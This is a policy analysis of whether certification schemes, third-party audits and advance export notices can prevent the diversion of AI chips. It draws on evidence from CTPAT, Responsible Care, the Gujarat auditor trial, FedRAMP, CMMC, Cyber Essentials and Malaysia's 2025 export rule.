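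Air carriers accounted for 35% of the members' incidents and sea carriers for 26%, although together they make up less than 1% of the membership. Sixty-five of these carriers had at least one incident, which is probably more than half of them, since the programme has fewer than about 110. An airline that moves cargo for thousands of customers will come across more contraband than a furniture importer, however careful both are. The number of incidents per member therefore depends a lot on how much cargo the member handles.

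CBP's guidance requires staff to investigate every incident involving a member and work out who was at fault. Staff completed 35 of these "post-incident analyses" in five years, or about one for every 63 incidents. Officials told GAO that staff do them only when the programme's leaders ask, and that the guidance is out of date.

It is also unclear how many members CBP punished. GAO first says that CBP suspended or removed 166 members, or 35% of the 480. Later it treats the 166 as records and reports 30 instances in which the same suspension seems to appear more than once, so the number of companies is probably lower. Ninety-nine of the records were missing at least one entry, and 59 didn't give the type of incident.

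GAO looked more closely at five randomly chosen members. CBP staff had noted that they would not investigate eight incidents, but gave no reason. One of these was an air carrier's link to a seizure of prescription medicines in September 2021. The same carrier had 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023, and three more during the suspension. CBP reinstated it in April 2024. By the end of September it had 76 more incidents, one of them on the day of reinstatement, and GAO found no further action from CBP in that period.

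The airline may not have been at fault, since smugglers could have used it without its knowledge. A change in how CBP recorded incidents probably also explains part of the increase in 2024. But a certificate is supposed to mean that somebody has looked into such incidents, and CBP had decided not to look into the 2021 seizure.

### Why the 1% figure misleads

About 174,000 of the 215,000 incidents, or 81%, involved express carriers, which deliver parcels door to door. CTPAT's log of members' incidents has no category for express carriers, so comparing the two totals makes little sense. The members' 2,200 incidents are about 5% of the roughly 41,000 that didn't involve express carriers. This figure is rough because an express company might belong to CTPAT as an air carrier.

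Members' recorded incidents then rose from 245 in fiscal 2023 to 1,043 in fiscal 2024. Officials said CTPAT had started logging seizures of chemicals used to make fentanyl and small trademark violations. The figures support this explanation. Trademark and other intellectual property incidents rose from none to 374, and a miscellaneous category rose from 16 to 371, while drug incidents fell by half.

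The earlier figures must therefore have been too low. CBP recorded more than 76,000 seizures of counterfeit goods from fiscal 2020 to 2023, but the CTPAT log linked only two intellectual property incidents to members in those four years. Even if most of the counterfeits came in express parcels, two incidents is too few to be believable for companies that bring in half the country's imports. The 2024 log is probably the best guide, and in that year members accounted for almost 9% of incidents outside express delivery.

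| What is counted | All incidents | Members' incidents | Members' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 to 2024 | about 215,000 | about 2,200 | 1% |
| The same, without express carriers | about 41,000 | about 2,200 | 5% |
| Fiscal 2024 only, without express carriers | about 12,000 | about 1,040 | 9% |

Other errors cause both undercounting and overcounting. The log covers only incidents that headquarters staff noticed in CBP's database of seizures, so it omits those that field offices found or that members reported themselves. Officials couldn't say how many were omitted. Staff also make a separate entry for each member linked to an incident, so one seizure can appear several times. GAO found four entries with the same date, place, drug and amount, each naming a different company.

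A 5% or 9% share of incidents is still low for companies with half of all imports. Very roughly, members had between a twentieth and a tenth as many incidents per dollar of goods as everyone else. But the value of imports is a poor measure of how many opportunities a company has to break the rules, since one shipment of aircraft engines can be worth as much as hundreds of shipments of shoes.

The biggest problem with the comparison is that CBP searches members less, and its database records an incident only when officers seize something. Suppose members and non-members each send 100,000 containers, and 100 in each group hold contraband. If officers open 5% of the non-members' containers and 1% of the members', they will find about five illegal loads among the non-members and one among the members. Members will appear to break the rules one-fifth as often, even though both groups smuggle at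 the same rate.

Less frequent searches could fully explain a tenfold gap only if officers searched members' cargo a tenth as often. Such a large difference in search rates seems unlikely, so members probably do smuggle less, but GAO's audit doesn't give the search rates needed to confirm this. CBP could find out by opening random samples of members' and nonmembers' containers at the same rate, regardless of tier, and publishing the results.

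### The audits of 2005 and 2008

GAO had been pointing out similar problems for twenty years. When CTPAT began, companies received benefits as soon as they applied, before anyone had read their security plans. CBP ended this in February 2004. But GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) found that companies still received benefits before anyone had visited them, and that CBP had visited only about 10% of its certified members in three years.

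The visits were lenient. CBP and the company agreed in advance which measures the specialist would check and where. CBP discouraged its specialists from using a checklist because it didn't want to appear to be auditing. One retailer bought most of its goods in Asia, but the team that checked its supply chain went to Central America. In response to GAO's criticism, CBP said that CTPAT was a voluntary partnership and that its purpose was not to confirm that importers obeyed regulations.

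By the 2008 GAO audit, CBP had written minimum criteria for most types of company and had visited 79% of certified members. It had also begun withholding fuller benefits from importers until after a visit. Specialists gave companies 30 days' notice and spent between four and twelve hours on site. They recorded their findings on an electronic form that filled in "no" for any question they skipped, so a reader couldn't tell a failed check from a skipped one. When specialists told a company to improve something, CBP had no systematic way to check that the company did.

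| | 2004 | 2007 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 7,312 | 7,948 certified | almost 11,000 |
| Staff | 40 specialists | 156 specialists | 157, all roles |
| Members per person | 183 | 51 | 70 |
| Annual budget | about $18 million | about $55 million | $40.5 million |

The programme was best funded around 2007. Since then, its membership has grown by more than a third, while its budget has fallen by about a quarter before adjusting for inflation. The budget per member is now about $3,700, down from about $6,900.

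GAO has marked all five of its 2005 recommendations as implemented, including one that CBP measure the programme's results. But CBP's measures covered things like how many companies took part and how smoothly trade flowed. In 2008 GAO asked for measures of whether supply chains had become more secure, and in 2026 it was still asking for goals that CBP could measure results against.

CBP seems to have become less strict with members linked to seizures. In 2005, officials said that such a member was supposed to lose its benefits and go to the front of the queue for a visit. Officials now say that staff decide case by case and try to fix the problem with the member first. They also told GAO that they hadn't planned for the work of handling members' incidents, partly because they don't expect members to have any.

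Agency officials have also misstated the history of their own criteria. They said that the 2020 security criteria were the first update since 2001, but GAO's 2008 audit lists new criteria that took effect for nine types of company between 2005 and 2007.

### Careful companies, or companies made careful?

Suppose 50 careful importers have one incident each in five years and 50 careless ones have four each. If only the careful ones join a certification programme, its members will have a quarter as many incidents as non-members, even if the programme hasn't changed anyone's behaviour. Economists call this selection. The programme has had an effect if some careless importers join and improve because inspectors visit them.

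Which of these explains a good record matters more for some purposes than for others. An authority that only wants to know whose cargo to check last can rely on selection. In the earlier invented example, exempting certified companies from screening worked as long as diversion was rarer among them than among shipments in general, whatever the reason. But an authority that wants audits to reduce total diversion, or wants to justify their cost, needs the audits to change what companies do.

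CBP couldn't easily tell whether joining reduces smuggling by comparing a company's seizures before and after it joined, because officers start searching a company less when it joins. Its recorded seizures would probably fall even if it smuggled as much as before. Some of the best evidence on voluntary programmes comes from chemical plants, because researchers can measure a plant's pollution the same way whether or not it has joined one.

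### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the industry's trade association had to accept six codes containing more than 100 management practices. For many years, no outsider had to check that members followed the codes, and the association expelled nobody for breaking them.

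King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They measured toxic emissions from the reports plants must file with the government, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the estimated norm for plants of its size in its branch of the industry.

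The firms that joined were larger and better known, but also dirtier than similar firms. Supporters of certification hope that cleaner firms will join. King and Lenox suggest that dirty firms had more to gain from the protection of a respectable label and from learning how others had cleaned up.

After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox were cautious about this result because it was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time. Few firms joined or left after 1990, so that test had little data. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. Still, King and Lenox found no evidence that membership helped.

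The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, so comparing only members' emissions before and after 1990 could have made Responsible Care look like a great success.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used instruments, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but shouldn't otherwise affect how much a particular plant pollutes, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. The method is reliable only if the instruments have no other influence on the plant's pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year.

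The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% on the same baseline.

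A plausible reason for the difference is that an accident hurts the company that has it, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If this is right, voluntary codes work best when they explain how to do something companies already want to do. Theft of chips or model weights resembles an accident because the data-centre operator loses customers and equipment. Diversion is more like pollution, since the operator can profit while others bear the harm. Certification might therefore reduce security risk more than it reduces diversion.

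### When outsiders do the checking

The Responsible Care studies up to 2001 covered a programme without independent audits, so their findings may apply more to weak certification than to certification in general. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Of these plants, 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine. In 1996 the industry association introduced reviews by other companies, a milder remedy than independent audits, but when the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information.

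From 2005, the association required every member to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used data on 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010 to compare accidents at members' plants and similar plants outside the programme before and after the change. They found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. They suggest that plants already had good reasons to prevent accidents, so an auditor added little.

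Li and colleagues report some evidence that members improved more on pollution than other plants did once the audits became compulsory. This makes sense if outside audits help mainly with things that companies would otherwise neglect.

Studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that relies on independent certification, are also fairly encouraging. A review by Li and colleagues cites Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), who found that certified plants went on to improve their environmental performance. Toffel found the standard more effective among early adopters. If that is generally true, a programme will achieve better results in its first few years than later, when companies join because customers expect it.

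Audits also need consequences. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to inspect each other. The institute covered fewer companies, which competed less with one another. More importantly, it could pass its findings to the government regulator. It did so twice, and after one of these reports the regulator inspected the plant itself and shut it down. King later wrote similarly about voluntary programmes in general in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He found that effective ones rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check members.

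CTPAT complicates this lesson, because it is a government programme and CBP already has the power to suspend members. CBP visited members but investigated very few of the incidents it found, and a threat of punishment does little if the authority rarely finds out who was at fault.

### What carries over to AI chips

A certification programme for data centres would be much smaller than CTPAT. BIS expected about ten applications for its 2024 programme, and even a programme with 100 members would need far fewer inspectors than the 157 people who run CTPAT. Officials could visit every site several times a year and investigate every discrepancy. Staff shortages made CTPAT's visits rare in its early years, but they would be a weak reason for a data centre programme to visit rarely.

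But a small programme makes it very hard to tell whether certification works. Suppose inspectors check ten certified data centres over a year, carefully enough to catch every violation, and find none. If a quarter of all the companies that might join were violators, ten chosen at random would all be clean about 6% of the time. A perfect record among ten members is therefore weak evidence that the true violation rate is close to zero. Officials would learn more from what inspectors found at each site, such as how many serial numbers matched, than from a count of members caught.

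Averages also matter less when a single shipment is worth so much. In the Super Micro case, about $2.5 billion bought roughly 80,000 chips. At those prices, the invented Malaysian order of 4,000 chips would cost about $125 million. Customs can tolerate a programme in which 4% of members have an incident over five years, because a typical incident involves a package of drugs or counterfeit goods. With chips, one bad member could matter more than all the good ones together. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the volume in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. If a chip programme treated an important member as CBP treated its air carrier, that member could let through tens of thousands of chips before being suspended.

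Customs officers also have a chance to find contraband as it crosses the border. A diverted server usually disappears after a lawful delivery, so officials can't rely on border searches to reveal which certified buyers are dishonest. They would have to visit the buyers and count their servers, and a certified company that nobody visited would have a clean record even if it had diverted servers. To compare certified and uncertified buyers fairly, BIS would have to inspect random samples of both equally often. It could inspect uncertified buyers only if their licences or sales contracts allowed it.

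In the AI chip supply chain, the opponent may also be a state. CBP designed CTPAT to stop terrorists from hiding weapons in cargo, but in 2008 GAO said there were no known cases of a container being used to move a weapon of mass destruction. CTPAT's record consists mostly of cases involving drugs, counterfeits and other ordinary contraband, so it provides almost no evidence of how well certified companies stand up to terrorists. A government that wanted AI chips could pay for a genuine data centre, run it honestly for two years and put someone loyal in charge of the inventory. A check of the company's past conduct would find nothing wrong. A government can also keep inspectors out, as China did when it refused to let CBP check CTPAT members' suppliers there.

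The chemical firms that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than their peers, so officials should also be cautious about who will apply for certification. Nobody checked those firms at the time, and supporters of certification reasonably expect inspections to keep smugglers away. But now that BIS requires licences for Malaysia and four other countries, a certificate that removed the requirement would be worth a lot to a dishonest buyer. Whether such buyers applied would depend on how hard the first inspection was to fool. CTPAT gives benefits first and visits later, which would be a particularly bad practice to copy because the chips could be gone before the inspector arrived.

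## Do audits find faults and make data centres safer?

An outside auditor helps only if it reports what it finds, and auditors often have a reason not to. The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and it can hire a more lenient one next year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomised trial among polluting factories in Gujarat, India.

### Factories in Gujarat

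Since 1996, a court order has required many of Gujarat's most polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and an audit firm couldn't work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

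With the board's cooperation, the researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups of roughly equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, in 2009 and 2010, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
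- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their figures matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The colleges also repeated some measurements at plants under the old system. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

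The four changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors signing up. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of dust readings just below the limit, while the colleges put only 14% there.

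The plants' average pollution then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between readings). Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The board's enforcement probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off electricity less than 10% of the time when a plant was slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when a plant was more than ten times over. Truthful reports changed what plants did where a severe penalty was likely. Better auditors would probably have done little for CTPAT, the American customs programme, because officials there investigated so few of the incidents they already knew about.

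In each year of the trial, roughly 30% of the plants filed no report, even though the board could close them for it. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among those that did not report under the old system.

### Which changes mattered

The researchers made the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If an authority assigns auditors but lets the fee fall below the cost of the work, auditors will still skip measurements. If it raises the fee but never checks the results, a dishonest auditor can keep the higher fee and also take a bribe. If it checks the results but lets plants choose their auditors, auditors still profit from a reputation for leniency.

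The evidence on the individual parts is weaker. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as their pay depended on accuracy. Auditors whose work had recently been checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that somebody might check there too.

The pollution board began assigning auditors at random and setting their fees in January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). But by 2019 it still wasn't repeating measurements at the plants, and officials read the auditors' reports instead. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. It is unknown whether auditors stayed honest without the repeat visits, but the researchers' reasoning suggests that some did not.

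BIS avoided part of this problem in its 2024 data-centre programme by giving inspections to its own officials. If it used private auditors, it could copy the Gujarat design by assigning an auditor to each data centre, collecting a fixed fee from the operator and sending a second team to some sites without warning. Suppose the operator in Malaysia has replaced 50 of its 500 servers with empty cases, and the first auditor has approved all 500. If a second team picked 20 servers at random and switched them on, it would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one fake.

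Repeat checks work for server counts because two teams counting the same servers should get the same number, just as two engineers measuring the same chimney should. Security is harder to check this way because competent assessors can disagree about whether an operator divides its network well enough or monitors its administrators closely enough, and much of what they know comes from documents the operator wrote.

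### Cloud services for the American government

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for US government agencies, so each agency doesn't have to vet the same service from scratch. A cloud company hires an accredited assessor to check its service against federal security requirements. FedRAMP staff and an agency that wants the service then review the results.

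ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, has reported on FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft package for sensitive government data. In 2020 FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypts data moving between servers. More than three years later, after 480 hours of review and 18 detailed technical sessions, they still didn't have what they had asked for. Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and that FedRAMP had no standard for such drawings.

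According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors hired by Microsoft, privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get enough information from the company either. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on such warnings in confidence because it knew they might not want to criticise a paying client in an official report. Kratos says it would never sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, and Microsoft says it cooperated with its auditors. If the reviewer is right, the assessors were more candid in private than in the work their client paid for, much as the Gujarat auditors were more truthful when the plant wasn't paying them.

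FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, then restarted it the next year under a new director. The new team examined only two of the many services in the package and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024 and warned agencies of unknown risks. It did so largely because agencies were already using the product, as the rules allowed during the review.

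BIS could face the same difficulty with chips. If it let an operator build up 4,000 chips under ordinary licences while considering the operator's application for a certificate, officials would later have to decide whether to refuse a certificate to a working data centre with paying tenants, which would be harder than refusing before any servers arrived.

ProPublica chose a case that had gone badly, so GCC High may not be typical. But GAO, which surveyed agencies and cloud companies more widely, also heard complaints that assessors were inconsistent. GAO also found nine agencies using cloud services that FedRAMP hadn't authorised, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Pushes OMB, GSA to Finalize FedRAMP Work*.

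Officials also lacked reliable figures for what approval costs. A GAO official quoted in MeriTalk's *GAO's Hinchman* said this would discourage agencies from sponsoring new services. FedRAMP has since proposed that cloud companies report what they spend on assessors, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*.

FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, yet it is approving services at a record pace. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses it, told ProPublica that FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risks, and "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". The GSA also denies that professional auditors have an inherent conflict of interest when the company they assess pays them. Many agencies don't have the staff to judge the risks themselves,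 so they rely on the company and its paid assessor.

An assessor can also do its job correctly and miss something important. In 2025 Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain its government cloud systems, including GCC High. Microsoft's security plan for the department didn't mention foreign engineers, although the company says it had told officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped the practice. Kratos, an assessor, told ProPublica that it determines whether "security controls are documented accurately". An auditor who only compares a data centre with its own security plan can't be expected to find a repair contractor the plan leaves out. A data-centre inspector would have to ask who repairs the servers and who can log in remotely, and check the answers against the access logs.

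### From a contractor's word to an outside assessment

American defence contractors used to vouch for most of their own cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which took effect on 16 December 2024 and is being phased in, replaces some of this with outside assessment. It has three levels, which DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) sets out:

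- At Level 1, contractors with the least sensitive information check themselves against 15 basic requirements every year.
- At Level 2, contractors must meet 110 requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. An outside firm assesses those whose information is critical to national security, and the others assess themselves.
- At Level 3, contractors on the highest-priority programmes must also pass an assessment by the Defense Department's own staff on 24 further requirements.

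The department revised the first version of the scheme after commenters asked it to lower the cost. As a result, contractors can still assess themselves for much of the work, and only those with more sensitive information need an outside assessor.

The inspector general examined how firms became Level 2 assessors. It reviewed 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023, ExecutiveGov reports. An accreditation body that works for the department at no cost had approved two of the 11 without keeping a signed code of conduct. The body had approved four without confirming that the person in charge of quality control was certified, and it hadn't adequately checked whether the required staff worked at any of the 11. It had verified the other ten of its twelve requirements. The department had no process of its own for catching these mistakes. When the inspector general published the audit in January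 2025, five of its ten recommendations were unresolved.

These are mostly failures of record-keeping. The inspector general didn't test whether the assessors find faults in contractors' systems, and neither did GAO when it looked at FedRAMP. To find out, the Defense Department's own assessors would need to do something like the Gujarat rechecks and repeat a random sample of private assessments. They already do this kind of work at Level 3.

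| | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Pollution board, rarely |
| Gujarat, in the trial | Researchers, at random | Central fund, flat fee | Independent engineers, at random and unannounced |
| FedRAMP | Cloud company | Cloud company | FedRAMP staff, largely from documents |
| CMMC Level 2, outside assessment | Contractor | Contractor | Quality control lead at the assessment firm |

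A chip programme could usefully copy two features of CMMC. First, CMMC makes its checks stricter when there is more to lose. An operator with 50 chips might assess itself, one with 4,000 might need an outside auditor, and one that stores a leading AI company's model weights might need government inspectors. Second, CMMC reviews assessment firms for foreign ownership, control or influence. An auditor with access to a data centre's floor plans and passwords would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

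### Do certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, provides the most quoted evidence that certification prevents attacks. Organisations voluntarily adopt five basic technical controls, such as firewalls. The cheaper of the scheme's two levels is a self-assessment that someone else verifies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified*.

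In October 2024 the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that the Cyber Essentials scheme was working and that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without a certificate (UK government, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the figure came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate. CyberSmart, which sells certification, reports an earlier official figure of 80%, from a comparison with uncertified organisations that held the same insurance policy (*Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report*, 2024).

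Selection could explain a lot of this. The Record reports that only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, well under 1%, held a certificate in early 2024. A 92% gap means that certified organisations make about one claim for every twelve made by the same number of others. If the most careful organisations in Britain were the ones that applied, the gap might have been that large before they were certified. The 80% figure is slightly better evidence, because every organisation in that comparison had thought about hacking enough to buy insurance.

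The controls probably explain some of the gap, since the scheme requires its members to have firewalls, and firewalls stop common attacks. But nobody has published a comparison that separates the effect of the controls from the effect of the sort of organisation that adopts them. The government's evaluation found that 80% of the organisations it surveyed thought a certificate could reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, but organisations that have paid for a certificate are likely to think well of it. A more informative study would compare suppliers whose customers forced them to get certified with similar suppliers whose customers hadn't asked.

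Insurance claims are also a poor guide to the kind of theft that worries AI companies, because a company may never find out that a spy has copied its model's weights. The originals stay in place, whereas a business that loses its files to ransomware will notice and may well claim.

### Reporting breaches after they happen

Certification is meant to prevent breaches, while a legal duty to report them lets officials learn of those that have already happened. American defence contractors, for example, must report cyber incidents under a contract clause that also covers protecting defence information. Officials can use a report to warn other data centres with the same equipment and to decide which site to inspect next, though it can't bring back stolen weights.

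A reporting duty that covered every data centre would also let officials compare certified and uncertified operators, which the Cyber Essentials figures don't allow them to do properly. They would have to interpret the reports carefully, because an operator with good monitoring will detect and report more break-ins than a careless one. Certified data centres could therefore look less safe because they were better run. Officials would also get no reports from an operator that was itself stealing from its tenants.

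### Security standards for AI data centres

FedRAMP and CMMC requirements were written for ordinary government and business computing and don't fit AI data centres perfectly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that the monitoring tools companies use on office networks may not keep up with the volume of data moving between AI chips. Operators may also hesitate to shut down machines after a suspected break-in, because every idle hour is expensive. Outside classified buildings, current standards rarely require enough protection against emanations, the signals that electronic equipment gives off and that a nearby spy with a receiver might be able to read.

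Several groups are writing standards to fill these gaps. The most demanding is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). SL5 is the highest of the security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, proposed in 2024. A system at this level could plausibly withstand the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers. The standard changes and adds to an existing catalogue of security controls from NIST. Its first version has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead. The goal is for data centres to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

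NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026. It analyses threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, and offers basic recommendations, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda NIST (2026) published for a workshop that month also lists a RAND standard for SL3, a less demanding level, and a framework for an AI data-centre standard from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

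Nobody appears to be auditing data centres against any of these yet. NIST's document is a draft, and the team behind the SL5 standard is still building mock data centres to test its ideas, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. A government that wanted to certify data centres in early 2027 would have to start from a general standard and add its own requirements for AI, as the Foundation for American Innovation recommends for now. A certificate issued on that basis would be little evidence that the data centre could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

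### Threats that a certificate doesn't cover

A competent auditor should be able to find ordinary weaknesses, such as an unlocked server room or outdated software. Fixing these would stop many criminals and some opportunistic thieves.

A capable state can look for flaws that no auditor knows about. In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud that FedRAMP had authorised, and stole emails from senior officials, including the commerce secretary. The breach shows that an approved service can fail against the kind of attacker that matters most for protecting AI weights. It doesn't show that approval was useless, since nobody knows how many attacks the required controls have stopped.

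Audits are weakest when the owner is dishonest, because the owner controls the building, the staff and the paperwork. American prosecutors accuse a former employee of the consulting company Accenture of hiding defects in a cloud platform from its assessors and telling colleagues to conceal the platform's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors haven't accused Accenture of wrongdoing. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly went further and filled warehouses with replica servers.

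A dishonest owner could also steal from tenants. Some AI chips offer "confidential computing", which is meant to keep data private even from whoever runs the machine. But *Security Architecture*, a document that accompanies the SL5 standard, notes that makers of commercial AI chips don't design these protections to resist physical attacks, such as an operator opening the server and attaching equipment to it. A tenant with valuable weights would therefore need some assurance that the owner is honest, as well as that the data centre is secure.

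Even unannounced visits leave gaps. If inspectors came four times a year at random, an owner who emptied the building the day after a visit would have three months on average before the next one. The Super Micro defendants allegedly sent a large batch of servers to China in only a few weeks. To notice a scheme that fast while it was under way, inspectors would need checks between visits, such as regular checks of the chips' locations.

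## Are advance notices accurate, read and acted on?

An advance notice stops a diversion only if somebody files it, the information in it is true, an official reads it in time, and that official has the power to act on it. In theory, requiring a notice before every shipment covers the months between random inspections, when a dishonest owner could empty a building.

A notice stops a shipment only if all four conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose 100 shipments in a year are headed for forbidden users. If each condition holds 80% of the time, notices will stop about 41 of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). If officials have the power to act only 10% of the time, notices will stop ten, even if the form is well designed and the other three conditions always hold.

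Even a false notice can expose a smuggler, for example if the reported data centre turns out to be an empty shed. So a notice needs to be true, or false in a way that somebody can check.

### Malaysia's export notice

South-east Asia's closest equivalent to an advance notice for AI chips is Malaysia's rule of 14 July 2025. The government based it on a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods not on the country's control list. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry presented the rule as a stopgap while officials considered adding the chips to the list (*Export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin*, 2025).

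The ministry's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* sets out the procedure:

1. The exporter compares the chip with a table of specifications. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* notes that the main category mirrors the American one. An H100 is far above the threshold of 4,800 TPP, and the table also covers servers that contain such chips.
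2. If the chip meets the specifications, or the exporter can't tell, the exporter fills in a form. It asks for the model, the quantity, the end user's name and address, the end use, the route, the carrier and the dates. It also asks whether the end user is a military body and whether anyone has sanctioned it.
3. The exporter emails the form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the chips move.
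4. The secretariat replies that the exporter does or doesn't need a permit.

A permit application must include a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin, according to Baker McKenzie. For American chips, Malaysia therefore relies partly on BIS to vet the buyer.

It is unclear who has to file under Malaysia's rules. The ministry's press statement said that all exports, transhipments and transits of powerful American chips now needed a permit, and its guideline calls for the form whenever a chip meets the specifications. But the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners says in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, the Act requires notice only if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that the chips may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie describes the same trigger and doubts how closely the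 ministry will look at chips going to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

A trader in Johor who sends 50 servers to a company in Shenzhen that makes a shopping chatbot could argue that no notice was due. The ministry would disagree, but nobody seems to have tested the point in court, so a smuggler could use the same argument as a legal excuse for not giving notice.

Someone who knowingly fails to file can get ten years in prison and a fine of 10 million ringgit, but the penalty for companies is modest. The maximum is 20 million ringgit, or about $5 million, which is around 4% of the roughly $125 million that the hypothetical order of 4,000 chips would cost. A company would also consider its chance of being caught, which depends on whether officials would detect that chips had left without a notice.

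### Did the rule fail, or did it never cover imports?

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of chip buyers and said his officials were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*. The 2025 notice would not have given him a list of importers even if it had worked perfectly, because it covers chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it. Importing them needs no permit, as the ministry confirmed in a statement quoted in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. His remarks therefore don't show whether the notice works.

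The missing import records make it almost impossible to know whether the export rule has worked, because officials can't compare the number of chips they find in a building with the number that arrived. The ministry also doesn't appear to have published how many notices it has received or how many permits it has granted or refused.

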